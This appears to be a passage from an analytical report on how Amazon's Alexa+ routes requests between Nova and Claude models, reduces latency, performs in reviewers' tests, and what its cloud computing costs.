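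On their test set, Feng and colleagues cut costs by 43.9% compared with always using the strongest Claude model, with no loss in average score. The router sent 54% of prompts to Haiku. Perfect predictions would have saved 70.5%. AWS advertises savings of "up to 30%" on its product page, *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing*. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a new customer, because the researchers tested on the same kind of data that they trained on and measured quality with a reward model. A reward model can assess how clear an explanation is, but not whether the right lamp came on.

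The router also takes time. In 90% of runs, the version Feng and colleagues selected took up to 36 milliseconds for a prompt of 500 tokens and up to 65 for one of 1,000, more than the "only a few milliseconds" they wrote that it adds. That is still short enough for a voice assistant. A version with about ten times as many parameters predicted scores slightly better but needed more than half a second for the longer prompt, possibly longer than the small model in the example takes to answer.

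It is not established that Alexa+ uses Intelligent Prompt Routing, and the product as documented would suit it poorly. It chooses between two models, which must come from the same family, so it can route requests between two Claude models or between Nova Lite and Nova Pro, but not between Nova and Claude. AWS has optimised it only for English, while Alexa+ also serves customers in Mexico, Brazil and continental Europe. The Claude models that AWS lists as supported date from 2024.

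Feng and colleagues also acknowledged that their router treats each prompt independently of the conversation around it. When Panay asked for something Mary would like, his request meant little without the slideshow that came before it. The product also can't learn from an application's own results, although Amazon could learn a lot from customers who repeat a request or immediately turn a light back off.

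Amazon could have used the same research to build a different router for Alexa+, or used the product for part of the routing. The limits may also be temporary. Kelly (2026) reported in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* on 1 December 2026 that AWS was introducing "smart model routing" in Bedrock, on the grounds that not every task requires a frontier model.

### How well routers work

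Routing research in 2026 has been rather discouraging. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on five collections of questions and compared each with an "oracle", an imaginary router that knows in advance which models will answer correctly. Even the best setups were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than the oracle. The top five methods were only 0.22 points apart on average. One of the best was also among the simplest. It finds similar questions in the training data and uses whichever model did well on those.

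Lu and colleagues, one of whom works at Amazon, think that routers mostly learn which models are good in general, rather than which questions will defeat the model they usually choose. In one of the collections, the questions that few models could answer made up 14% of the total but accounted for about 65% of the gap to the oracle. Giving eight of the routers ten times as much training data and better ways of reading the questions raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. The researchers suggest that a router may need to see the start of a model's answer to predict how good it will be, though a voice assistant has little time for this.

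Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers, in 14 configurations, on 800 tasks ranging from coding to office work. Amazon's router was not among them. They compared each router with a random choice between two good models, Google's cheap Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's expensive Opus 5. They matched the costs, so a router that cost as much as sending 30% of the tasks to Opus was compared with sending a random 30% there. None beat random choice, and the worst was 10.5 points less accurate.

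The main reason seems to be that the two models were well chosen. Gemini was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus and cost 96% less, so even a good router could gain little by picking between them. Wang and colleagues built a router that avoided the faults they had found in the others, and it did no better than chance on accuracy either. Many of the commercial routers spread tasks over a long list of models, most of which were worse value than these two. If the same is true of voice assistants, which models Amazon includes matters more than how well it picks among them.

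They also found that scoring models by quality and cost can send the hardest requests to the weaker model. In the invented example, suppose a request is so hard that the small model has a 5% chance of success and the large one 15%. With λ back at 0.005, the small model scores 0.05 − 0.035 = 0.015 and the large one 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. The small model gets the request because the extra money for the large one would probably be wasted. Wang and colleagues argue that people would want the stronger model to try, though they accept that this is a judgement. For an assistant, the better choice depends on what happens after a failure. A customer may prefer a quick "I can't do that" to a slow wrong answer, but a small model may give a wrong answer instead of saying that it can't help.

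Routers can also choose a more expensive model than a question needs. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) found that when the budget was generous, several routers sent nearly every question in one collection to GPT-4, the most expensive model available. Choosing the cheapest model that answered correctly would have required GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of the questions. The routers had learned that GPT-4 was usually better, so they chose it even when a cheaper model would have done equally well.

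None of this shows that Alexa+ routes badly. Researchers mostly test routing on exam-like questions, where it is hard to tell from the wording which model will succeed. Household requests vary much more, and a command to turn on a light is easy to distinguish from a request to plan a trip. Routing should save a lot of money if the system would otherwise use a large model for both.

The research also suggests that a fixed table, which assigns a model to each Alexa+ expert, would be a sensible choice for Amazon. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) restates averages from Li and colleagues' comparison of small models, in which the best single model answered 68.0% of questions correctly and the best router 71.9%. Using the best model for each type of question, chosen with hindsight, gave 73.1%. Alexa+ already has to work out which expert a request needs, so looking up the model in a table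 would add almost no delay. The table would do badly on requests that are unusually hard for their type, because it would send both "Turn on the lights" and "make the room look like a sunset, but leave my reading lamp alone" to the smart-home model.

Routing is riskier for multi-step tasks. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) found that two of three routers cut costs by about 90% on tests of calling APIs, which is close to what Alexa+ does. On software repairs that took many steps, all three routers cost more than no routing. If a router gives a single step to a model that is too weak, the whole repair fails, and the benchmark adds the cost of that failure to the total. Planning and booking a holiday is probably somewhere between the API tests and the software repairs.

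Amazon can exchange models freely, which creates another difficulty if its router is trained. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a router becomes outdated when its models change, because it learned the strengths of the old ones. Feng and colleagues cut the time needed to add a model from two or three days of training to three or four hours, but they still needed graded responses from the new model first. A table is easier to update, though someone still has to test the new model on each job.

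The survey also criticises combining all errors into one score. A router that uses a large model for a simple command wastes a little money, while one that gives a difficult request to a weak model may produce a wrong action, and some wrong actions are much worse than others. A quality of 0.98 may be acceptable for choosing a song, but the remaining 2% matters much more when Alexa+ is unlocking the front door. The formula can account for this only if someone at Amazon has decided how much worse one error is than the other.

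## How many models are made to act quickly and as one assistant

Choosing a suitable model isn't enough to make Alexa+ fast. In an early internal demonstration, Alexa+ took more than 30 seconds to play a song, a delay that Rausch called "excruciating" in The New York Times' *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025). Rupanagudi wanted Alexa+ to acknowledge even a complicated request, such as the one about his dog's lunch, within a couple of seconds. Customers expect almost no delay when they switch a light on or off. Amazon's engineers had to get several LLMs to meet these targets while sounding like one assistant.

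### Starting early

Tran's team first tried methods that programmers used long before LLMs, such as making API calls in parallel, according to the re:Invent talk that Kazuya transcribed. If Alexa+ needs a weather forecast and a calendar that each take 0.4 seconds to arrive, fetching them together takes 0.4 seconds instead of 0.8. This works only if neither call depends on the other's result. For example, Alexa+ can't text a friend the time of a lunch booking until the restaurant has confirmed it.

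With another method, streaming, Alexa+ starts work while the customer is still talking. When someone says "let me know when", Alexa+ can begin selecting an expert that handles timed events, such as the reminder expert. This guess may be wrong, since the full sentence could be "let me know when Lincoln was born", which is a request for a fact. If the guess is right, part of the work is already done when the customer stops speaking.

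Prefetching begins even sooner, when a customer says "Alexa". Amazon's software then looks up the device, its time zone and the customer's account in case the request needs them. Much of this information goes unused, but looking it up takes little effort.

Tran said these methods helped but soon reached their limits. They mostly reduce delays outside the LLM, and the LLM itself was the largest source of delay.

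### Giving the model less to do

Most of the prompt is the same for every request. It describes Alexa, what customers may ask for and which experts are available. Prompt caching saves the results of processing this text and reuses them. Tran said no such product existed when Amazon started, so his team developed one with AWS and its model suppliers. Prompt caching has since become a standard feature.

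The cache works only if the unchanging text comes first. An LLM's computation for each token depends on the tokens before it, so software can reuse saved work only up to the first token that differs from the earlier prompt. Suppose a prompt has 3,000 tokens of fixed instructions and 200 tokens about the customer and the request. If the instructions come first, the model has to process only the last 200 tokens, but if the customer's name is at the top, it has to process all 3,200.

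However, this order can reduce accuracy. Tran found that models give more weight to instructions near the end of a prompt, but caching puts Amazon's permanent instructions at the beginning.

The engineers also shortened the prompt. A smart lamp may have a long identifier that is unique worldwide, but the model only has to distinguish it from the others in the house. Software can replace the identifier with something like "L1" and restore the original in the model's output. This also helps caching, because if two households say "Alexa, stop", a different identifier in each prompt would prevent the second from using the first's saved result.

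Models divide text into tokens differently, and Tran warned against relying too much on one model's method. A replacement that saves tokens with Nova may save fewer with Claude, and a new version of either model could change the savings. The team also shortened the instructions, sometimes asking an LLM how to make them clearer.

Output length affects speed even more than prompt length. Tran said that generating a token took the models "multiple orders of magnitude" longer than processing one in the prompt. An LLM can process many input tokens at once but can't generate output tokens that way.

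To make responses faster, Amazon switched off visible step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, in the version customers use. With it on, a model writes out its thinking before it acts, for example that the customer seems to want a reminder, so it should look up the reminder expert. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a 20-token API call takes 0.2 seconds, and 150 tokens of reasoning beforehand add 1.5 seconds. Engineers still use chain of thought to find bugs.

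Tran acknowledged that thinking out loud can make a model more accurate, so Amazon's approach can reduce accuracy. "Turn on the lights" requires little thought, but the loss could be larger for a request like the one about Daisy. Tran did not say whether Amazon makes exceptions for difficult requests.

Calling the model less often was "by far" the most effective change, according to Tran. Suppose that booking a table requires separate APIs to find a restaurant, check its free times and reserve one, and that the model takes 0.4 seconds to choose each call. The three choices then take 1.2 seconds. If Amazon combines the three APIs into one, the model makes one choice in 0.4 seconds, and ordinary code does the rest, but the model can no longer rearrange the steps for an unusual request.

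Fine-tuning also helped, because a model specialised for Alexa's requests can work faster than a general one. According to TechNews, Amazon has more recently used caching and more deterministic responses to avoid unnecessary inference, which also saves money.

### Acting on a guess

Alexa+ can also start acting on a request before its larger, more accurate model has finished processing it, a technique called speculative execution. The request goes to that model and a small, fast one at the same time, and Alexa+ begins to carry out the small model's answer while the large model is still working. If the two answers agree, the action is already under way. Otherwise, Alexa+ discards the early work and carries out the large model's answer.

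Amazon has published no timings, so this example of the time saved uses invented numbers. Suppose the fast model takes 0.3 seconds and is right 80% of the time, the slow model takes 1 second and is always right, and the action takes 0.5 seconds. With only the slow model, every request takes 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 seconds.

With both, the early action finishes after 0.8 seconds. Alexa+ holds the result until the slow model confirms it at 1 second. When the fast model is wrong, the right action can't start until then, so the customer waits 1.5 seconds as before. The mean is

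0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1 seconds.

This technique saves 0.4 seconds on average, but Amazon has to run both models for every request, and one early action in five is wasted. The technique saves much less time when the action is quick. If switching on a lamp takes 0.1 seconds, the average time falls only from 1.1 to 1.02 seconds, because Alexa+ still has to wait for the slow model.

Alexa+ could skip the wait and let the lamp come on after 0.4 seconds, but then one customer in five would see the wrong thing happen first. Tran therefore said that an early action must be harmless or reversible, which makes charging a credit card a bad candidate. Searching for restaurants is a good one, because it can be slow and the customer never sees a search that Alexa+ discards.

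Tran also mentioned "idempotent" APIs, which have the same effect whether software calls them once or many times. Repeating such a call is safe, but a call based on a wrong guess can still cause problems. For example, a command to switch on a light is idempotent, but a wrong guess could switch on the light in a sleeping child's bedroom.

### Predictable lights and varied conversation

Customers want "turn on the lights" to do the same thing every time, but would soon tire of an assistant that always gave the same answer to "I'm bored". Tran said that Alexa+ might respond by offering music or returning to an earlier conversation about travel. LLMs are naturally better at variety than consistency, because they usually choose each token partly at random from the likely next tokens.

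As the engineers tuned Alexa+ for accuracy and speed, it became "more and more robotic", so they had to undo some of the tuning and allow more variation. Tran gave no measurements, but the result is easy to believe because short, uniform replies are faster to produce and easier to test, but duller. Without this tuning, the LLMs were too wordy. Rausch told The New York Times that Alexa might initially have answered a request for a 10-minute timer with a 500-word essay on the history of kitchen timers.

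Alexa+ leaves the action itself to deterministic software, but this only partly solves the problem, because the LLM can still send that software a different instruction each time. Tuohy gives an example in *Alexa Plus is smarter — but it’s not yet smart enough*, a September 2025 review for The Verge. Classic Alexa did what she asked when she said "turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes". Alexa+ sometimes said that it had to create a Routine, which it then didn't run, and at other times turned the fan on and never turned it off. She tried about a dozen times without getting a consistent response.

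### One personality

If Nova tells a joke and Claude answers the next question, the customer should not notice the switch. Amazon wrote in 2025 that it optimises every model in Alexa+ to reflect Alexa's personality, which it described as smart, considerate, empathetic and inclusive, with a sense of humour. Rausch told Automated that Alexa is also humble, loves science and supports Seattle's sports teams.

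Customers can adjust this by choosing a style, such as brief, chill or sassy. Rausch said that over 90% of customers keep the style they pick. Many people never revisit a setting once they have changed it, so this figure may overstate how successful the styles are.

Amazon hasn't explained how it gives the models the same personality. Rausch spoke in general terms about training data, further training and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its responses. Neither he nor Tran said whether Amazon had fine-tuned Claude for this. Amazon could instead describe Alexa's character to Claude in the prompt, which would be simpler but would use more tokens.

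For a shared personality to be useful, the models also need a shared memory. A customer who has just heard about Santa Barbara may ask "what is the weather like there?", and the model that gets the question has to interpret "there" as Santa Barbara, even if another model gave the previous answer. Tran said the prompt can include past conversations, but as with household facts, each addition may slow the model down or distract it.

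### Checking facts and blocking harm

An LLM's training data doesn't include this morning's news or the number of speakers a customer owns. Alexa+ therefore uses grounding, in which software retrieves relevant information and adds it to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on that information. For news, Amazon made agreements with the Associated Press, Reuters, The Washington Post and more than 200 other outlets. For household requests, the information can include a list of devices or what the customer has asked Alexa+ to remember.

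Grounding reduces invented answers but doesn't eliminate them, because the software may retrieve the wrong information or the model may fail to use what was retrieved. In Notebookcheck's *Alexa+, the Liar?* (2026), the reviewer asked how deep Lake Neufeld in Austria is. Alexa+ said it was only a few metres deep, but its actual depth is 24 metres. The reviewer thinks Alexa+ confused it with the shallow Lake Neusiedl. When he typed the question into the Alexa app to get a screenshot of the mistake, he got the right answer every time.

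Alexa+ also makes mistakes about Amazon's own products. Rausch told Automated that Alexa must be "an expert on herself", so that a customer who can't do something at least learns why. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, the technology reviewer David Pogue describes asking Alexa+ in the summer of 2026 how to see a history of his commands. It directed him to a series of nonexistent buttons in the Alexa app. It also told him that a laptop cost $639 while displaying an Amazon page that listed it at $696.

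Amazon uses what Tran called a "belts and suspenders" approach to safety. It instructs the model in the prompt to behave safely, and separate guardrails check the model's inputs and outputs in case the instructions fail. Rausch cited an outside test in which Alexa resisted every attempt to make it change the facts of a news story, while two well-known chatbots did worse. He named neither the tester nor the chatbots, so the comparison is hard to assess.

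Anthropic counts resistance to jailbreaking among Claude's "best in class" safety features. This resistance can help only with the requests or steps that Claude handles, so Amazon needs its own checks for the others. Anthropic gave no figures for how well Claude resists attacks in Alexa+. Resistance to jailbreaking also has little to do with the failures customers complain about, most of which follow innocent requests.

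### What reviewers found

The most specific timings are from 2025, when Tuohy waited up to 15 seconds for some responses and over 10 for the weather or a song. Lights and thermostats reacted fast enough, which she attributed to direct connections within the home.

Reviews from 2026 suggest that the problem persisted, though their measurements are less precise. In *Alexa+ alla prova*, an Italian test from June, Moauro (2026) called speed the weak point, particularly when Alexa+ had to reason more. Later that month, Notebookcheck reported that even simple commands took noticeably longer than before on older devices, although the wait was only a few seconds. In November, the German reviewer Martin Thalberg complained in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) that just controlling a light felt as if it took forever.

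Amazon says its newest Echo devices are faster because it optimised them for Alexa+, and some of Notebookcheck's readers agreed. This is plausible, but a new speaker can't speed up Claude, which runs in Amazon's data centres. Google seems to have a similar problem. Forkast reports that Tuohy and her colleague Nilay Patel found Google's new Gemini-based home assistant slower than the one it replaced. Some of the delay therefore probably affects any assistant that uses an LLM to handle simple voice commands, such as turning on a light.

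The longest wait anyone timed in 2026 came from an account error rather than a slow model. Pogue asked for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five" and got two wrong recordings, followed by 23 seconds of silence. Alexa+ then said it was running fine. After hours of troubleshooting, he found that it had treated his paid Spotify account as a free one, which can't play songs on request.

Pogue gave Alexa+ 135 tasks and found that it got about half right. It handled his calendar flawlessly and ordered an Uber without trouble, but when he asked for a video about bicycle valves, it showed him videos about a war. He took many of the tasks from Amazon's list of things to try, so they include more new and difficult features than most people use in a day. That makes this a fair test of what Amazon advertises, though the result is a poor estimate of how often Alexa+ fails in everyday use.

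Simple requests went wrong too. For *Why Is Alexa+ So Bad?* in Wired, Rogers (2026) tried Alexa+ in a kitchen for over a month. When asked for Charli XCX, it played a song by Sombr, and when told "Play a song by Lucy Dacus", it searched YouTube for those exact words. Naming the song, the artist and YouTube in one carefully built sentence worked, but LLMs were supposed to make such "Alexa speak" unnecessary.

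In 2025, Tuohy had not seen Alexa+ do anything bizarre in her smart home, such as turn up the heating unasked. But when Thalberg named a lamp and a brightness, Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating. He went back to classic Alexa after a week.

Alexa+ keeps listening for a few seconds after it replies, so that customers can continue the conversation more naturally, without repeating the wake word. A Notebookcheck reviewer set a timer while his parents were talking nearby and later found that Alexa+ had deleted it, apparently because it was still listening and mistook something they said for a command.

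Some reviewers were more positive. Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* calls Alexa+ a much better assistant and smart-home controller, though it describes the app as a mess. Notebookcheck also considered Alexa+ a great advance, especially for complicated questions. People who write about a product because it annoyed them are not a random sample of customers, and according to Amazon, few customers switch back, which suggests that most tolerate the faults or don't encounter many. Still, critics using different devices in several countries describe much the same problems.

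Amazon told Pogue that his account "does not reflect the experience most customers are having", and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs. With his permission, its engineers reviewed his Alexa+ history to find out what had gone wrong. Amazon's records may well show which model handled each request, but when Alexa+ played the wrong song, Pogue could not tell whether Nova or Claude had chosen it.

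## How much of the work goes to Nova and how much to Claude

Amazon has given only one figure for how Alexa+ divides its work between Nova and Claude. In February 2025, a spokesperson wrote in reply to CNBC that Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks. CNBC's two unnamed sources had said that Claude handled the vast majority of customers' questions. The two claims measure different things, which explains much of the disagreement.

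### The 2024 reports

In June 2024 Alexa did not seem to use Claude. The former employees who told Goldman about privacy concerns also blamed Amazon's "ego-driven internal politics" for this. Amazon Q, the company's assistant for businesses, already used Claude, so Amazon had no general objection to it. According to one of Goldman's sources, Alexa's researchers were still working on an in-house model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They had trained it on 3 trillion tokens, while Meta had used 15 trillion for the smaller Llama 3. Amazon called the former employees' information "dated" and denied that Claude was off-limits.

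By the end of August, the five people who spoke to Bensinger expected the new Alexa to run "primarily" on Claude. They said Amazon had turned to Claude because it performed better than the company's own models. Amazon did not deny this, and a spokeswoman said it starts with models it built but uses a variety, including some from partners.

The only Amazon model she named was Titan, an older family, because Amazon did not unveil Nova until December. Bensinger's sources were therefore comparing Claude with Nova's predecessors, so their account is little evidence of how Claude compared with Nova. Their account was also partly a forecast about a product they expected in October. By the time Alexa+ appeared, Amazon had new models of its own and a commercial reason to show that it used them.

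### The dispute with CNBC

Two days after the unveiling, CNBC published a story that NBC Miami also ran as *Amazon's most powerful new Alexa features being powered by Anthropic's AI* (2025). Its sources said Claude was handling the "vast majority" of the questions customers had been asking. They also said Claude had tackled the complex tasks that Amazon showed on stage and the queries that needed "intellectual heft", while Amazon's models did work that required less reasoning.

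Amazon called the information "false". Its spokesperson gave the 70% figure, said Nova's conversations included "complex requests", and wrote that the split "doesn't matter" to customers because both models are excellent. Amazon did not define a complex request or say how many of them Nova had handled. CNBC did not report what period its sources were describing or where they worked.

Amazon also didn't explain who had been talking to Alexa+. Early access began in March, so the four weeks in the figure ended before the public could use the product. The conversations presumably came from employees and other testers, who may repeat a command many times to check a fix, or try difficult requests that a family would rarely make. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary households. The sources' claim is weak evidence for the same reason, since their "customers" must have been testers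 too.

The choice of four weeks may also matter. Nova had been out for almost three months by then. If Amazon was moving work from Claude to Nova that winter, Nova's share would have been highest in the latest weeks, and a source thinking of December could honestly have remembered Claude doing most of the work. There is no direct evidence that Amazon did this. But if Bensinger's sources were right about August and Amazon was right about February, the split must have changed between those months.

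### What the executives said

The executives who gave interviews that week praised both companies' models but avoided saying how the work was split between them. For TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*, Lance Ulanoff asked Rausch how much of Alexa+ was Claude. Rausch replied that Nova models "are definitely where we start" and praised their price, latency and accuracy. He called Anthropic a "really important partner".

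"Start" could mean that Nova gets the first try at each request, or that engineers try Nova first when they build a feature and use Claude where Nova falls short. Rausch told VentureBeat that he "cannot say" which model produced any given response, which may mean that he didn't know or that he wasn't free to tell.

Panay told CNBC that Anthropic's model was "incredible" and that "Alexa picks the right model to get the job done", which would be true however the work was divided between Nova and Claude.

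Krieger, Anthropic's product chief, came closest to describing Claude's role. He told VentureBeat that models at the level of Claude 3.0, from early 2024, would have struggled with the demonstration because it required using many tools at once. In PYMNTS's *Anthropic CPO*, he described Anthropic's contribution as frontier models and knowing how to make them work for "really complex use cases". Both remarks fit the claim that Claude did the hard tasks on stage, though Krieger did not say so and had an obvious interest in presenting Claude as the model for hard work. Anthropic declined to comment on CNBC's story.

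*Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that Peter DeSantis, Amazon's AI chief, acknowledged in June 2026 that the company's models "haven't been at the frontier". This admission is better evidence, because if Amazon's software really matched each task with the best model, Claude should have received many of the hardest ones. But a model behind the frontier can still book a restaurant table, so the admission doesn't show that Nova did only easy work.

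### Five measures of a share

Amazon counted conversations, and one conversation can contain many questions. It could also measure how often the software calls each model, how many tokens the model reads and writes, how many difficult tasks it completes, or how much Amazon spends on it.

Suppose that Alexa+ has 100 conversations. Nova handles 70 of them, mostly short commands, at 500 tokens each. Claude handles the other 30, which are longer, at 5,000 tokens each. Nova processes 35,000 tokens and Claude 150,000, so Claude's share of the tokens is

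150,000 / (35,000 + 150,000) ≈ 81%.

Suppose also that a Nova conversation takes 2 model calls and a Claude conversation takes 12, that Claude gets 20 of the 25 difficult tasks, and that a Claude token costs Amazon five times as much as a Nova token. All these numbers are invented.

| Measure | Nova | Claude | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Model calls | 140 | 360 | 72% |
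| Tokens | 35,000 | 150,000 | 81% |
| Difficult tasks | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| Spending (cost of one Nova token = 1) | 35,000 | 750,000 | 96% |

With this traffic, Amazon could truthfully report that Nova handled 70% of conversations, even though Claude accounted for almost all of the spending on models.

Each measure also depends on how Amazon counts. The 500 tokens in the example exclude the fixed instructions in every prompt. If those instructions take up 3,000 tokens and Amazon counts them again for each call, Nova's total rises to 455,000 and Claude's to 1,230,000, and Claude's share falls from 81% to 73%.

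Difficulty is even harder to measure. *From Demo to Production*, by Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam, three Amazon engineers who worked on video search for Alexa+, argues that what matters is how hard a request looks to the customer, because this determines how good a result people demand and how long they will wait. The software can still fail at a request that looks easy, as Tuohy found with her bathroom fan. Amazon's "complex requests" and the sources' tasks of "intellectual heft" may not be the same requests.

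The word "handled" is unclear, because Nova and Claude may both work on one conversation. For example, if Nova takes part in 75 out of 100 conversations and Claude in 80, and every conversation uses at least one of them, then 55 use both, and Amazon and Anthropic can each claim that their models handled a majority. Similarly, if a small Nova model starts an action through speculative execution and Claude confirms it a moment later, Amazon could credit either model. Claude also did not necessarily handle the 30% or so left over from Amazon's figure, since Alexa+ has other models too.

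### Where the accounts still conflict

The token example does not fully reconcile the claim by CNBC's sources with Amazon's figure, because the sources spoke of questions. Suppose again that Nova handles 70 conversations and Claude 30, and that each Nova conversation contains one question. Claude then answers most of the questions if its conversations average more than 70/30, or about 2.3 questions, which is quite plausible. To answer 80% of the questions, a reasonable reading of "vast majority", Claude would need an average of 9.3 per conversation. People do not often ask a speaker nine questions in a row, and some of Nova's conversations would surely have follow-up questions too. The sources' claim about volume and Amazon's figure probably can't both be right unless the two models shared many conversations or the sources meant an earlier period.

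The claims about difficulty are easier to reconcile. Amazon wrote that Nova's conversations included complex requests, and the sources said that Claude did most of the harder work. These claims would both be true in the table, where Nova handles 5 of the 25 difficult tasks. They conflict only if Amazon meant that Nova handled most of the complex requests, or if the sources meant that it handled none.

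Amazon had the records to remove this ambiguity. A separate percentage for complex requests would have answered the more damaging part of the story, but Amazon gave only an overall one. This weakly suggests that the percentage for complex requests was less flattering. Amazon also used "false" very broadly. One source had said that Amazon's free use of some of Anthropic's capacity had expired, and that Claude was helping with product search and advertising elsewhere in the company. The reply that CNBC quoted addressed neither point.

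Nova probably handled most of the testers' conversations in February 2025, and Claude probably did a disproportionate share of the difficult work. Amazon gave a specific number, while the two sources may have known which model ran the demonstrations without having seen the traffic data.

### Evidence since then

Amazon does not appear to have published a newer figure. *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era* lists both Nova and Claude among the systems behind Alexa+ but gives no percentages. The "over 70" that Rausch mentions there is the number of models, not a percentage. AWS's description of Alexa+ also names both but doesn't say how the work is divided between them.

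Both the users and the models behind the 70% figure have since changed. Tens of millions of people have replaced the testers. Amazon introduced a new generation of Nova models in December 2025 (Amazon, 2025), and Anthropic has released several generations of Claude. Ordinary customers may ask for lights and music more often than testers did, which would favour a small, fast model. They may also have longer conversations as they get used to the product, which could favour Claude.

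The best later evidence comes from internal documents dated between late 2025 and early 2026, which TechNews summarised as showing a move away from Claude. In The News International's *AI's new metric* (2026), Pareesa Afreen wrote that Amazon was routing more traffic through its own weaker models than to Anthropic's, which suggests a majority for Amazon's models. However, the line under the headline describes a change, with more requests going to in-house AI and fewer to Anthropic's. The article gives no percentage, so Nova could have gained a great deal of traffic without reaching half.

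Some reports that seem relevant to Alexa+ are about a different product. The summary at the top of The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026) lists "Alexa" among the tools that rely heavily on Claude, but the article itself names Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's store. That assistant's reliance on Claude doesn't show which model Alexa+ uses for a request such as setting a kitchen timer.

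### What Amazon would have to disclose

To resolve its dispute with CNBC's sources, Amazon would have to publish its counts for those four weeks in 2025, with conversations and questions listed separately, and explain who the testers were and what it meant by a complex request.

The counts should cover a recent month of public use, so that they describe Alexa+ as it is now. For each version of each model, Amazon could give the number of requests, calls and tokens, and show repeated instructions separately. It would have to report how often Nova and Claude worked on the same request, and whether it counts early guesses that Alexa+ discards. It should also define difficult tasks before counting them, for example as requests that need at least three API calls, and publish how many each model completed correctly. Amazon may not want to reveal what it pays Anthropic, but outsiders could roughly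 estimate the amount from the token counts and public prices.

The labels "Nova" and "Claude" may be too simple. The Decoder's *Amazon engineers are reportedly distilling Anthropic models to cut costs* describes engineers making cheap substitutes for Claude for internal use through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. It is not known whether Alexa+ uses any of these substitutes. If it does, Amazon could count a request as handled by its own model even though that model learned the task from Claude. Ergo, Amazon's newest model, would also have to be counted separately if Alexa+ adopts it. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes Ergo as a model for coding and other complex business tasks and does not mention Alexa+.

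Even a complete count of the requests each model handles would not show how much Alexa+ depends on Claude, because Nova might do nearly as well on the requests that Claude now receives. Amazon could find out by switching Claude off for a random sample of customers and comparing their requests' success rate with that of other customers. Its engineers can already change models while Alexa+ is running, so they may well have run this test.

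## What Claude costs Amazon and how cost changes the routing

Early in 2026, Alexa+ was on course to use about $1.7 billion of cloud computing that year, which put its use per customer well above Amazon's target. Business Insider reported this in July from internal documents, which also describe how Amazon planned to use Claude less. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic publishes what Amazon pays for Claude, but reporters have learned some of how Anthropic calculates the bill, and the method is due to change in 2027.

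### Why a request to Alexa+ costs more

Classic Alexa's language models were small and had little to read besides the customer's sentence. An LLM is far larger and also has to read Amazon's instructions. As a rule of thumb, a neural network does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Suppose an old model had 10 million parameters and read 10 tokens, while an LLM has 100 billion parameters and reads a prompt of 3,200 tokens:

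2 × 10 million × 10 = 200 million operations

2 × 100 billion × 3,200 = 640 trillion operations

That is about 3 million times as much work. The sizes are invented. The difference in cost per request is much smaller, because caching avoids a lot of the work and both versions of Alexa also have to recognise speech and contact other services.

Anthropic's public prices give a better idea of the money involved. The Changelog (2026), a technology newsletter, gives the price of Claude Sonnet 5 from September 2026 as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. If Alexa+ calls this model with a 3,200-token prompt and gets 50 tokens back, the call costs

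3,200 × $0.000003 + 50 × $0.000015 ≈ $0.0104,

or about 1 cent. A customer who makes 20 requests a day, each needing three calls, would cost Amazon about $18.60 a month. A Prime membership costs $14.99 a month, as eWeek (2026) points out, and that money also has to pay for deliveries and films.

Amazon can't be paying anything like this for most customers. If caching made the 3,000 tokens of fixed instructions 90% cheaper, the same person would cost about $4 a month. If only 3 of the 20 daily requests then went to Claude, Claude would cost about 60 cents a month, and Amazon would also pay to run the other 17 on cheaper models.

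Prime members pay a flat fee, so Amazon gets no extra payment when they use Alexa+ more. Amazon reports that people talk to Alexa+ about twice as much as they did to the old assistant. Any return has to come from elsewhere, such as Prime sign-ups and shopping. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in July that shoppers who try Alexa+ join Prime at nearly 25% higher rates, according to Retail Dive (2026). He has also written that customers order three times as often through Alexa+ as before.

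These figures are hard to compare with the costs. People who try a new shopping aid may already have been more likely to join Prime. Existing members use the assistant too, so new members account for only part of its use. The extra orders could be worth more to Amazon, but the number before the tripling is unknown, and some of those orders would otherwise have gone through its website.

### The cost documents

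The documents date from late 2025 to early 2026, according to TechNews, so they were several months old when Business Insider wrote about them. The $1.7 billion was a forecast of the cost of the AWS services Alexa+ uses. These presumably include storage and ordinary software as well as AI models, so the figure isn't the amount Amazon pays Anthropic.

The forecast was nearly three times the 2025 cost. That increase alone would not be alarming, because Alexa+ had no public users until March 2025 and was about to open to the whole United States. But the cost per monthly active user was also about 60% above Amazon's target, which growth in the number of customers doesn't explain.

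Amazon has not published how many people use Alexa+ each month. If it were 50 million, the forecast would come to $34 per person for the year, compared with a target of about $21. For the same number of users, whatever it was, the target implies total costs of

$1.7 billion / 1.6 ≈ $1.06 billion,

which is about $640 million less than the forecast. Business Insider reported possible savings of nearly $450 million. The forecast probably doesn't include them, since it was based on the current pace of spending and the savings were still only proposals. In that case, Amazon could achieve all of them and still spend about $1.25 billion, or 18% more than the target allows. If the forecast did already include them, the original problem was even larger, with costs heading for about $2.15 billion.

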